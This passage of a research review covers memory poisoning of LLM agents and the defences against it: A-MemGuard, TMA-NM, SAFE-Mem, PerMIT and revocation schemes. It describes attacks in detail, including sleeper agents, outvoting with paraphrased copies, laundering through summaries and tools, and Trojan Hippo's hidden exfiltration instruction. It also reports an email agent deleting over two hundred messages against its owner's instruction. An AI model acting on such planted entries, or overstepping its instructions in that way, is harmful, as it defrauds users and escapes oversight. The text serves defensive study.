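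In the tests, each agent's trust score was α/(α + β), where α grows with good behaviour and β with bad. Agents started at 2/3. After 200 operations each, honest agents averaged 0.946, while an agent that poisoned the memory scored 0.048. A "sleeper" agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then injected contradictory content fell 72%, from 0.902 to 0.249.

That drop may come too late, because a thief needs only one false refund note. If every bad write adds the same amount to β, the score is inversely proportional to a total that grows steadily. The total grew 3.6-fold over the 100 bad writes and had to grow 3.0-fold to bring the score down to 0.3, so the sleeper could make about 77 bad writes before losing access.

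The tests used synthetic data, and Bhardwaj didn't measure how often a poisoned entry changed another agent's behaviour. The score also rates the agent that wrote the entry, not the outsider who supplied the information. A support agent that accurately summarises hundreds of tickets deserves a high score, but its note about the false ticket gets the same score.

### Consensus among entries

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) describes A-MemGuard (Wei et al., 2025) as checking for consensus among the lines of reasoning that different memories lead to. Suppose the operations agent retrieves five notes about refunds. Four lead it to check with finance before paying a new account, and the fifth leads it to pay at once. The version of A-MemGuard that Jiang and colleagues built for their own tests would flag the fifth note and discard it.

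*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested A-MemGuard on MPBench, the memory-poisoning benchmark by Dash and colleagues. It counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. A-MemGuard reduced the success rate from 26.7% to 13.1% with GPT-5.6-terra, but only from 49.8% to 41.0% with GPT-4o-mini.

An attacker can try to make a claim the consensus by planting several copies of it. With GPT-4o-mini and A-MemGuard, attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time with three paraphrased copies and 68.1% with five. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the copies outvoting the genuine entries. But the rate rose about as much without a defence, from 45.1% to 76.5%, so repetition may simply have made the model more likely to accept the claim. With GPT-5.6-terra and A-MemGuard, five copies did no better than three.

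The consensus check also discards genuine entries that disagree with earlier ones. For example, it may reject a genuine note that a customer has changed banks, because the note disagrees with every earlier one about that customer's account. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations with no attacks in them, the check lowered GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 50.2% to 38.1%.

### Laundering

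Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that such checks fail because an attacker can get an entry's apparent trust raised without anyone trusted approving it. This is laundering, and it can happen in three ways:

- *Summarising.* The support agent rewrites the ticket as its own note.
- *Echoing through a trusted tool.* An agent passes the ticket to the company's form-filling tool, and the tool returns the same claims under its own name.
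- *Planting copies.* An attacker sends several tickets that describe the same false refund rule, so the rule seems to have independent support.

Let D(x) be the level that a defence gives to entry x, on a scale that runs from untrusted through agent-written to trusted. Let τ be any sequence of these steps. Louck defines a defence as *malleable* if laundering can raise an entry's level:

*D(τ(x)) > D(x) for some entry x and some τ.*

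Stricter content checks don't solve the problem. Louck had a language model score entries from 0 to 100 for how malicious they looked and tried different thresholds for blocking them. The test used three models, 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% |
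| 75 | 25.9% | 100% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100% |

Only a threshold that blocked everything stopped every attack.

A system can instead record which entries each new entry derives from, but summarising may erase the link. In another test with three models, allowing actions when the record was inconclusive let 78% of the summarised attacks succeed. Refusing such actions stopped all of these attacks, but also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear origin. This stricter policy still let 74% of the echoed attacks through, because those entries had a genuine link to a trusted tool.

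### Labels that rewording can't raise

Louck's own design, TMA-NM, fixes an entry's label when an agent writes the entry. A monitor outside the model chooses the label based on the channel through which the text arrived, and ignores any claims the text contains about itself. Text from outside can't justify any consequential action, such as a payment. An agent's own notes can inform its answers, while a user's words and the output of trusted tools can justify actions.

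As in SPA, summaries and tool outputs are no more trusted than their least trusted input. This rule misses cases where a tool receives only trusted inputs but returns an outsider's text. Suppose the operations agent looks up a customer by a trusted customer number, and the database returns a comment that the customer typed last year. The company would have to keep that database off its list of trusted tools or label the comment field separately.

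If an action depends on a value from an untrusted entry, such as the account number in the refund note, TMA-NM allows it in two cases:

1. At least two independent trusted parties vouch for the same value. They must have separate cryptographic identities and administrators, and must not draw on the same source. The company's customer registry and the bank might qualify, but two tools from one vendor wouldn't.
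2. The user approves the exact action. The approval works once and covers the tool, the value, the amount and the time. If anyone changes the account number afterwards, the approval is void.

These rules adapt nonmalleable information flow, so untrusted entries can never raise their own trust level. For example, ten untrusted tickets that list the same account number do not confirm that number.

### What do TMA-NM's three theorems establish?

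Louck wrote a model of the memory in TLA+, a language for describing how systems change state, and used a program to explore every state it could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. It counts as secure if no untrusted entry ever causes a consequential action without those confirmations or the user's approval. Within this model, the three theorems are:

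1. If a gate decides from content, or from a derivation record that rewording can change, an attacker can get past it. The program found the shortest kind of example: write an untrusted entry, paraphrase it and act on it.
2. Without labels fixed at writing time, the system can reach an insecure state.
3. With those labels and the two promotion rules, all 3,270 reachable states are secure.

A real store may have thousands of entries, so checking 3,270 states is weak evidence on its own. Louck also used the program to check that no single step can lead from a secure state to an insecure one, and argued by hand that this holds for any number of slots or sessions. The argument is plausible because each step changes only one entry or one decision, but nobody has yet turned it into a fully machine-checked proof.

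The third theorem is also partly built into the model, because the condition for acting on an entry is the same as the condition for security. The check shows that no other step bypasses that condition, but it can't show that two confirmations are enough to make a payment safe.

### How did TMA-NM perform in tests?

Louck compared five setups on eight language models, using tasks such as making payments, changing settings and sending data. The table gives percentages averaged over the models. The last column covers legitimate actions that the agent took automatically even though nobody had confirmed the external value they relied on.

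| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions taken automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Derivation records | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

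Two of the rival defences did no better against laundering than no defence. But Louck wrote simple stand-ins for each type of defence and didn't run the systems they represent. The stand-in for content scoring accepts a value if any supporting entry looks harmless or if two entries agree, which is quite unlike how SuperLocalMemory scores agents. The stand-in for FIDES and CaMeL treats everything in memory as trusted, so it can't stop a poisoned entry. Jiang and colleagues point out that this stand-in's failures don't show that every deployment of FIDES or CaMeL would fail.

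TMA-NM's zero also depends on the monitor labelling every channel correctly, an assumption that a compromised trusted tool would break. Under that assumption, the result held in more realistic settings. When agents worked over several turns and fetched poisoned values themselves, they made the attacker's payment or transfer in 61.7% of runs without a defence and in none of 128 runs with TMA-NM. The labels also survived in Mem0, even though Mem0 rewrites what it stores, because the monitor keeps its own record of them.

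Promotion rules help agents complete tasks. When Louck switched off promotion through independent parties, the task completion rate fell from 96% to 77%, although attacks still failed.

TMA-NM covers one agent's memory and excludes memory shared across agents. At the company, the support agent's monitor records that the refund note came from a ticket, but the operations agent's monitor can identify it only as a note from another agent. To close this gap, the note would have to carry its source label, and the second monitor would have to rely on labels assigned by the first. Louck leaves such an arrangement to future work.

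### Trusting an entry for some uses

Li and colleagues ran a strict version of TMA-NM that withheld every entry derived from external content. Attacks on MPBench almost disappeared, but the agents could recall at most 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked them to remember. Users often made these requests while sharing a document, so the agents stored them together with outside text.

That version is stricter than Louck's design, which lets untrusted entries inform answers. But a version that blocked only security-relevant values still let 39.4% of attacks succeed with GPT-4o-mini. The results differ mostly because MPBench counts a misleading answer as a successful attack, whereas Louck counts only consequential actions.

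SAFE-Mem lets an agent use the same entry for one purpose and not another. It divides text into individual claims and places each on a scale according to how far it would bind the agent:

*description < attribute < preference < rule < permission*

A claim in memory has one of three levels, from lowest to highest: a description reports what somebody said, an attribute is a fact about someone, and a permission changes what the agent may do. The claim's authority depends on its source. An external document can support only a description, while a user's own words can support any level up to permission. The claim's usable level is the lower of its own level and the highest level its source can support.

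"Finance has approved this refund" would be a permission if it came from finance, but in a customer's ticket it only describes what the customer claimed. The operations agent can retrieve it to find out what the customer wrote, but not to decide whether it may pay the refund. A user can raise a claim's trust level by asking the agent to remember it, but only within the scope of the request, so asking the agent to remember a preference can't create a permission.

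The first figure in each table cell is the attack success rate on MPBench, and the second is the share of explicit requests to remember something that the agent later fulfilled.

| Defence | GPT-5.6-terra | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% / 75.9% | 49.8% / 79.5% | 10.9% / 71.5% | 41.1% / 78.3% |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1% / 70.3% | 41.0% / 73.5% | 7.1% / 56.2% | 18.7% / 64.7% |
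| TMA-NM, strict version | 2.7% / 9.6% | 2.4% / 9.6% | 0.5% / 2.4% | 1.4% / 2.0% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% / 86.3% | 6.2% / 85.9% | 1.5% / 84.3% | 1.9% / 83.1% |

SAFE-Mem also limits which users a claim can affect, which matters when several users share a memory. In a test with hospital records, a malicious user planted entries to make the agent look up the wrong patient. The agent wrote code for the wrong patient in response to 72.4% of the victim's questions, but SAFE-Mem refused to run any of it because the patient number came only from another user's entries. Without this limit, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

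The user remains a weak point, because someone who tells the agent to "keep the settings in this document" promotes text that they may not have read closely. With GPT-5.6-terra, 103 of the 370 claims that SAFE-Mem promoted came from such requests.

### PerMIT's confirmation gate

PerMIT goes further than TMA-NM by hiding untrusted text from the planner until someone approves it. It trusts only what the user types and what a person or a checking model confirms at a gate. The planner works with memory through seven operations:

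| Operation | What it does | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Stores a note by the planner | An acknowledgement |
| Recall | Opens an entry | The text if the entry is readable, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Sends a quarantined reader to search untrusted memory | A handle |
| Crystallize | Has the reader write a summary, which stays untrusted | A handle |
| Display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
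| Confirm | Asks for approval of exact content for a named use | The decision, and access to a copy if approved |
| Evict | Deletes an entry | An acknowledgement |

The planner can reread its own notes, but those notes don't authorize it to use a sensitive tool. All tool outputs start as untrusted, even those from tools the company considers reliable.

Suppose an employee asks the operations agent to pay the refund in case 42:

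1. The planner uses *fill* to look for the account number and receives a handle. It would receive the same reply if the reader had found nothing, so the reply reveals nothing about the store.
2. The planner passes the handle to the payment tool, which opens the gate.
3. The gate shows the employee the exact account number, where it came from and the request that led to it.
4. If the employee approves, PerMIT makes a trusted copy for use with the payment tool, and the payment goes ahead. If not, nothing happens. In both cases the original entry stays untrusted.

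### What do PerMIT's two theorems guarantee?

The first theorem, *Action Integrity*, concerns the values that reach sensitive tools. Each one must either match something the user typed or be a value that the user approved, character for character, for that tool. The second, *Reasoning Integrity*, compares two runs with the same starting state, user input, random choices and schedule, but different untrusted content. If DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and Beh is the planner's behaviour, then:

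*DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) implies Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2).*

An attacker can therefore influence the planner only by changing something on that record. Jiang and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean for a single user and runs of any length, so the proofs don't have the size limit of TMA-NM's model. They proved the shared-memory results only by hand.

Neither theorem shows that an approval was wise. Action Integrity assumes that whoever approves a value intends to use it with that tool, and a careless employee or a fooled checking model would break this assumption.

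An approval in PerMIT can also apply to later payments, because PerMIT attaches it to a value and a tool rather than to a single transaction. If the employee approves an account for Ann's refund, the agent may later send Bob's refund to the same account without asking again. TMA-NM's single-use approvals would prevent this, but employees would have to confirm more payments and may stop reading a prompt they see all day.

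### Results on Trojan Hippo

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction. The agent stores this instruction, which is to forward the user's message to the attacker if the user mentions something sensitive, such as their health or finances, in a later session. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then a usefulness score. The usefulness score is the harmonic mean of seven abilities, so it falls to zero if the agent loses any one of them completely.

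| Memory and defence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable memory, no defence | 0% / 82 | 10% / 67 | 80% / 54 | 20% / 99 |
| Searchable memory, A-MemGuard | 0% / 34 | 15% / 69 | 70% / 51 | 25% / 83 |
| PerMIT, approving everything | 0% / 96 | 10% / 91 | 10% / 90 | 0% / 86 |
| PerMIT, the agent's own model deciding | 0% / 90 | 0% / 87 | 0% / 89 | 0% / 79 |

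No attacks on PerMIT succeeded when a model decided what to approve. But even with a gate that approved everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection came from earlier steps. For example, the quarantined reader may return a clean value or refuse to pass on the attack. The checking model may have had few attacks to catch, so this result doesn't establish that it is good at catching them.

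The benchmark has 20 test cases for each memory design. If PerMIT faced the same number, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 14%. Jiang and colleagues also note that nobody has yet searched for attacks designed to persuade the checking models.

Checking also blocks some requests from honest users. The agents' own models rejected 9% to 14% of legitimate requests at the gate, while two small Qwen models rejected 8% to 32%, depending on the agent they were checking.

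### How many checkers does an entry need?

If one checker makes too many mistakes, the company can require several to agree. Suppose each of three checkers wrongly accepts 10% of bad entries and their mistakes are independent. The share that passes all three is:

*0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%.*

Now suppose the three checkers are copies of the same model, and a further 5% of bad entries fool every copy. Those entries always pass, and the rest pass at the old rate:

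*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.*

This is about 50 times as many. Using ten copies would only reduce the share to 5.0%. Adding checkers also causes more good entries to be rejected. If each checker independently accepts 90% of good entries, only 73% will pass all three.

Correlation also makes each additional vote less useful. Most bad entries that the first two copies accept are of the kind that fools every copy, so the third copy accepts about 86% of them (0.051 divided by 0.0595) and catches only 14%. It would catch about 85% of bad entries that no other copy had checked.

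Louck tested a related problem by letting an attacker take over some of the trusted parties that vouch for a value. When the monitor required two confirmations, compromising one party achieved nothing, but compromising two independent parties let 67% of attacks succeed. Compromising two parties that shared a provider did as much damage when the monitor counted their votes separately, but none when it treated them as one party.

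Independent checkers must still be able to recognise the error. Ahn and Chang's auditor flagged the planted medical claims in only 3% of attempts. If three independent auditors each missed 97% of such claims, 91% would get past all three. For the refund note, an employee who phones the customer and another who checks finance's records are more useful than three models that read the same text.

### Promotion by a community

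PerMIT lets an entry earn shared trust through individual users' approvals. It logs each approval with the exact content and the tool it was for. When enough different users have approved the same entry for the same tool, the entry becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can skip the gate. Each identity counts once, so an attacker can't reach the quorum by approving an entry repeatedly.

In the main setup, ten approvals promote an entry to higher trust. A rejection freezes the promotion and sends the entry to a panel of up to 31 later users. The entry needs 20 acceptances to be promoted again, and 12 rejections remove it from the shared store.

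Jiang and colleagues calculate how often a poisoned entry could get through if honest reviewers catch at least 60% of them. They assume that the attacker controls two identities, one of which can join the panel. There are then two ways in:

- Without a dispute, eight honest reviewers must all accept the entry. The probability is at most 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%.
- After a dispute, at least 19 of 30 honest panel members must accept it. The probability is at most about 0.83%.

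Together, these two figures give a bound of about 0.9% per attempt. Raising the quorum from ten to fifty would hardly lower the bound because it reduces only the first figure, while better reviewers would reduce both.

Each reviewer must also meet the 60% figure on entries that earlier reviewers have accepted. Copies of one model may not do so, as the third checker's 14% illustrates. Five billion simulated attempts stayed within the bound, but the simulated reviewers had preset accuracies, so this tests the protocol's mathematics more than reviewers' ability to spot a false entry. The bound covers only a single attempt, and an attacker may be able to submit many variations.

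### Ninety agents build a shared memory

Jiang and colleagues also let groups of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents build a shared memory without human help. The agents worked on simulated telephone-company support problems, wrote down what they had learned and reviewed one another's entries. The researchers ran each group size once with each of three models. The groups of 90 ended with 45 to 64 shared entries.

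A new agent then tried 24 other support tasks, once with the shared memory and once without it. With the memory from the groups of 90, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.80 and Kimi-K2.5's from 0.79 to 0.89. GLM-5's score was already 0.96 without the memory and barely changed. In a similar experiment with banking tasks, the memory made no detectable difference, probably because agents could already look up what they needed.

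To test security, the researchers submitted 12 entries containing direct malicious instructions, and the agents promoted none of them. With only 12 attempts, the true promotion rate could still be as high as about 22%. The researchers wrote the entries by hand and didn't adapt them to the reviewers. They also counted only promotions, so an individual agent could have accepted a malicious entry without affecting the result.

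Each group used one model family to write, check and review its entries, which left them most exposed to shared mistakes. Jiang and colleagues themselves recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users, because correlated verdicts made both wrongful promotions and wrongful removals more likely in their simulations.

The filter may also have kept out useful knowledge. When new agents received the groups' entries without the promotion step, they scored higher with all three models (0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.00 for GLM-5). Without that step, the stores held 66 to 71 entries instead of 45 to 64. The comparison didn't include an attacker.

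## What can go wrong when every label is right?

Even if every label in a shared memory is correct, a high-trust agent that reads it can reach a false conclusion, miss something important or use a permission that has expired. A label records where an entry came from and what it may authorise, but not whether the entry is true or what the writer left out.

### A permitted answer can still be wrong

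Suppose an employee asks the operations agent whether a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent finds a note from the support agent that reports a change, and answers yes. The note is correctly labelled as public and untrusted, and no rule forbids the agent from using it to answer a question. The employee then types the new account number into a payment request. Because the number now comes from the user, SPA and PerMIT would both treat it as trusted.

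Bayes' rule shows how far the employee should believe the note. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the supplier has changed its account. An honest support agent reports a change in 95% of the cases where there was one and in 5% of the cases where there wasn't. After a report, the probability of a real change is:

*(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 68%*

Almost a third of the reports are false, even though the writer is honest and rarely makes mistakes, because real changes are uncommon. Giving this writer a higher integrity level wouldn't change the figure.

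Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the writer is hostile and always reports a change. A report then follows 96% of real changes (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2) and 24% of the cases with no change (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2), so the probability becomes:

*(0.10 × 0.96) / (0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.24) ≈ 31%*

The note has the same text and label in both calculations, but even a 5% chance of a hostile writer lowers the probability from 68% to 52%. The company would have to estimate that chance from its experience of fraud.

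A second report from the same writer hardly helps, because a hostile writer would send both. It raises the probability from 31% to 34% if an honest writer's errors are independent. A matching report from an unconnected writer who is equally likely to be hostile raises it to 64%.

The most reliable remedy is to phone the supplier on a number the company already has, but this takes an employee's time and delays the payment. The agent could also answer that a support note reports a change and that nobody has confirmed it. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if the employee takes the warning seriously. TMA-NM wouldn't stop the misleading answer because it restricts only actions.

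### Trusted memory can corrupt itself

An agent's memory can also become wrong without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) mentions an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when it condensed its context, then deleted over two hundred messages that it was only supposed to review. The instruction came from a fully trusted source, but a label can't help when the summary leaves the instruction out.

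The EAL-BENCH benchmark measures how accurately a memory reflects permissions as they change. One language model, the *writer*, reads a company's messages and maintains a record of who may do what. A second model, the *executor*, is given only that record and decides whether to carry out a request. A ledger hidden from both models contains the true permissions. The requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, so that one is authorised and the other isn't.

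In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a vendor, and later restricts the permission to lunches. A purchasing system then lists the vendor under "lunches and reception refreshments". The system has no authority to grant permissions, but the writer adds refreshments to the permission. When someone later requests $6,000 of refreshments, the executor places the order.

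The study covered purchasing, cybersecurity and securities trading, with seven writers and two executors. Both executors had made no mistakes when given correct memories. Some writers received the whole history at once, while others updated the memory after each block of messages and never saw the earlier blocks again. The table shows results for memories with a fixed format. Each cell gives the share of unauthorised requests that the executor carried out, followed by the share of authorised requests that it carried out.

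| How the writer maintained the memory | Purchasing | Cybersecurity | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it once from the full history | 1.5% / 98.7% | 0.6% / 94.9% | 0.3% / 94.0% |
| Updated it block by block | 26.6% / 96.2% | 10.5% / 88.4% | 45.9% / 98.8% |
| The same, with a rebuild every three blocks | 5.6% / 96.6% | 6.6% / 92.7% | 0.7% / 98.8% |
| The same updates, then filtered by source | 7.0% / 12.8% | 10.5% / 88.4% | 1.2% / 28.0% |

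With block-by-block updates, the memory wrongly recorded up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests as authorised, with the highest rate in trading. Cerruti and colleagues call this *false authority*. The executor acted on it in 99.0% of the trials where it was present. When the researchers repeated the same 390 trials with a corrected memory, the executor took one unauthorised action. A more careful executor would therefore help little, because it cannot tell that the record is wrong.

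In purchasing and trading, most errors began when somebody without authority repeated an old permission. To test this, the researchers generated purchasing histories that differed only in how many of these repetitions followed a change. False authority occurred in 0.5% of unauthorised requests with no repetitions, 17.5% with two and 13.4% with four.

Filtering by source is the remedy closest to an integrity label. It keeps a permission only if every message the record cites came from someone entitled to grant permissions. The filter removed most of the false authority in purchasing and trading, but it also deleted valid permissions whose records cited a colleague as well as the approver. It made no difference in cybersecurity, where the records already cited the right officer but many contained permissions the officer had since revoked.

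Most of those cybersecurity errors happened because the memory service rejected an update that was too long or badly formatted, so the old permission stayed in force. In a smaller test with four writers, doubling the memory's capacity reduced unauthorised actions from 12.5% to 1.6%. A company could also suspend the affected permissions whenever an update fails, but this would block legitimate work until someone fixed the record.

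Rebuilding the memory from the full history was the best general remedy, but it required the writer to process 1.2 to 3.0 times as much input, and its success depended on timing. In one run on the longer purchasing cases, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% with a rebuild after the last block. With a rebuild two blocks earlier, it was 48.1%, no better than the 38.0% without rebuilding, because the misleading messages arrived afterwards. A company can't know when the last misleading message will arrive.

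Agents can also misread their own records. In another test, the researchers added a line to the history after each of the executor's decisions. One executor referred an unauthorised $5,700 order for coffee service to a person for approval. The writer read the log line about this and created a permission for exactly that order. Across all the runs, writers created 171 permissions that cited only such log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. After three rounds, the share of authorised requests that executors carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the comparison runs.

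The tests used synthetic cases and included no models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the rates may not apply to a company's own agents. Replacing the executor's memory with the full history isn't safe either. In the cybersecurity cases, executors that read the raw messages carried out 33.6% of the unauthorised requests.

### Silence and flooding

A low-trust writer can mislead the operations agent by writing nothing. Integrity labels are attached to entries, so they can't show that an entry is missing. In the supplier example, if an honest writer reports no change, the probability of a change falls from 10% to 0.6%. If there is a 20% chance that the writer is hostile and always stays silent, it falls only to 2.7%, which is more than four times as high.

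The company could number its tickets and have the operations agent check that every number has a matching note. This requires a note for every ticket, however trivial, and catches only missing notes. A note that mentions the refund but leaves out the customer's warning about a stolen password would pass the check.

A low-trust agent can also write too much. MemClaw, the shared-memory service that Margalit and colleagues tested, accepts at most ten writes per second from each customer organisation. The cap protects the service, but one busy agent could use up the allowance that the organisation's other agents need. Separate caps for each agent would prevent this, but would also delay honest notes during a real surge in tickets.

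Filters against repetition can also block corrections. MemClaw rejects entries that closely resemble existing ones before it checks for contradictions. In a test with pairs of contradictory facts, this filter rejected 206 of 400 writes. Margalit and colleagues attribute this partly to their repetitive test text, but two notes that differ only in an account number are also nearly identical, so a false note that arrives first could keep out the correction. When both facts got through, MemClaw marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. Checking for contradictions first would let corrections in, but would require the slower check on every near-copy.

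Even a true and correctly labelled entry is useless if the search doesn't return it. Suppose a search returns ten entries, and finance's warning about a supplier is as relevant as each note that mentions the supplier. With 20 such notes, the warning has a 10 in 21 chance of appearing, or about 48%. With 200 notes, the chance is about 5%.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, describes a partial remedy. His system checks whether a reader may see each entry before ranking the results, so entries the reader isn't allowed to see can't displace those it is allowed to see. He confirmed this in 10,000 simulated histories. But the operations agent is allowed to see the support agent's notes, so they can still push the warning out of the results. The company could reserve some places in each search for finance's entries, but then customer notes couldn't use those places, even on days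 when finance has nothing relevant.

### Revoking an entry and everything derived from it

Trust also changes over time. A company may discover that a note was false, that an attacker controlled the support agent last week, or that a policy no longer applies. The labels on the affected entries still correctly record their origin.

Revoking an entry then involves more than marking it:

1. Searches must stop returning the entry as current.
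2. The system must find the summaries, search indexes and cached copies derived from it, and stop agents from relying on them.
3. It must work out new values from the sources that remain.
4. It should keep the old text somewhere, so that an auditor can later find out why an agent acted as it did.

Some memory systems don't reliably do even the first of these. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five systems an old policy and its replacement, then asked questions that depended on the policy. In one scenario, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000 and the new one forbade it. Two of the systems returned both policies, though one did so only with a changed setting. In every scenario, these two ranked the revoked policy first, and the agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

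A check on origin wouldn't have helped, because the company itself had written the old policy. The agents also received only the text of each entry, not the mark showing which one was invalid. Shen and colleagues propose a guard that withholds revoked entries when an agent reads the memory. The guard works only if the system exposes the mark or the returned policies visibly conflict.

Finding the derived entries is harder. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) record which entries support which others. Suppose a note with a supplier's account number supports a summary, and an agent uses that summary to plan a payment. When the company corrects the number, the system marks the note as replaced, the summary as needing verification and the plan as a historical record. The idea comes from *truth maintenance systems*, which date from the 1970s and withdraw a conclusion when a premise fails.

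The full system made 3 errors on 300 test questions. Without the step that passes changes along the links, it made 11, a difference too small to rule out chance. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links by hand, whereas a real system would have to record them whenever an agent writes something, including when a model combines ten notes into one paragraph.

The revocation counters in *ClawMMU* would avoid the search for copies, even after someone restores an old backup. Liu's system likewise treats an entry as current only if none of its sources has been revoked. Under this rule, summaries can take a lot of work to maintain. If a summary draws on 20 notes, each with an independent 2% chance of revocation, it has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of losing at least one source. Someone would then have to rewrite it, even if the revoked note had contributed only one sentence.

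Deleting outdated memories doesn't add correct ones. In a test in *MemShift* (2026), a program deleted every memory that Mem0 had derived from an outdated record. For one group of affected items, Mem0 then gave the correct new answer only 25.0% to 30.8% of the time.

An agent can instead reread the original documents whenever it needs an answer. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) compared this with repairing or rebuilding a memory in a task about patients' medication. With a Qwen model, agents that reread the documents never listed a drug from a document they weren't allowed to use, while agents with a memory did so for two to four of eight patients. With a Mistral model and larger sets of documents, rereading led to one such error, compared with six after a rebuild and five after a local repair. Eight patients are too few for a firm conclusion, and rereading gives up much of the time a memory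 is supposed to save.

Revocation also can't recover a refund that the company has already paid. *ClawMMU* lists actions taken before a revocation as an open problem. A waiting period before large payments would give the company time to discover a false note, but honest customers would have to wait too.

### Organisations that rank sources differently

So far, one company has decided which sources to trust. Suppose that the company, its bank and a supplier share a memory, and that each ranks three sources of account numbers from most to least trusted:

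| Organisation | Most trusted | Second | Least trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | company ledger | bank registry | supplier portal |
| Bank | bank registry | supplier portal | company ledger |
| Supplier | supplier portal | company ledger | bank registry |

A vote doesn't produce a common ranking. Two of the three organisations place the ledger above the registry, two place the registry above the portal, and two place the portal above the ledger. This is called Condorcet's paradox. Integrity rules based on these majority rankings would let a false number in the portal flow into the ledger, then into the registry and back into the portal, so they would no longer protect any of the three.

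Requiring unanimity has the opposite effect. Nothing could flow between these sources, because the three organisations don't agree on the order of any two. Every label could correctly identify the source of an account number, and the organisations would still disagree about what a number from that source may be used for.

The decentralized label model lets each organisation keep its own policy, so they don't need a common ranking, but an entry that affects all three needs all three to endorse it. They could instead agree on narrower rules, for example that a supplier's new account number takes effect only after the bank has confirmed who owns the account. They would have to negotiate such a rule for each kind of data, and the supplier would have to accept that the bank can delay its payments.

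There is little evidence about how AI agents would handle such disagreements. EAL-BENCH assumes a single recognised authority in each case and doesn't include conflicting policies, and *ClawMMU* leaves open who should hold authority in a system with several agents.
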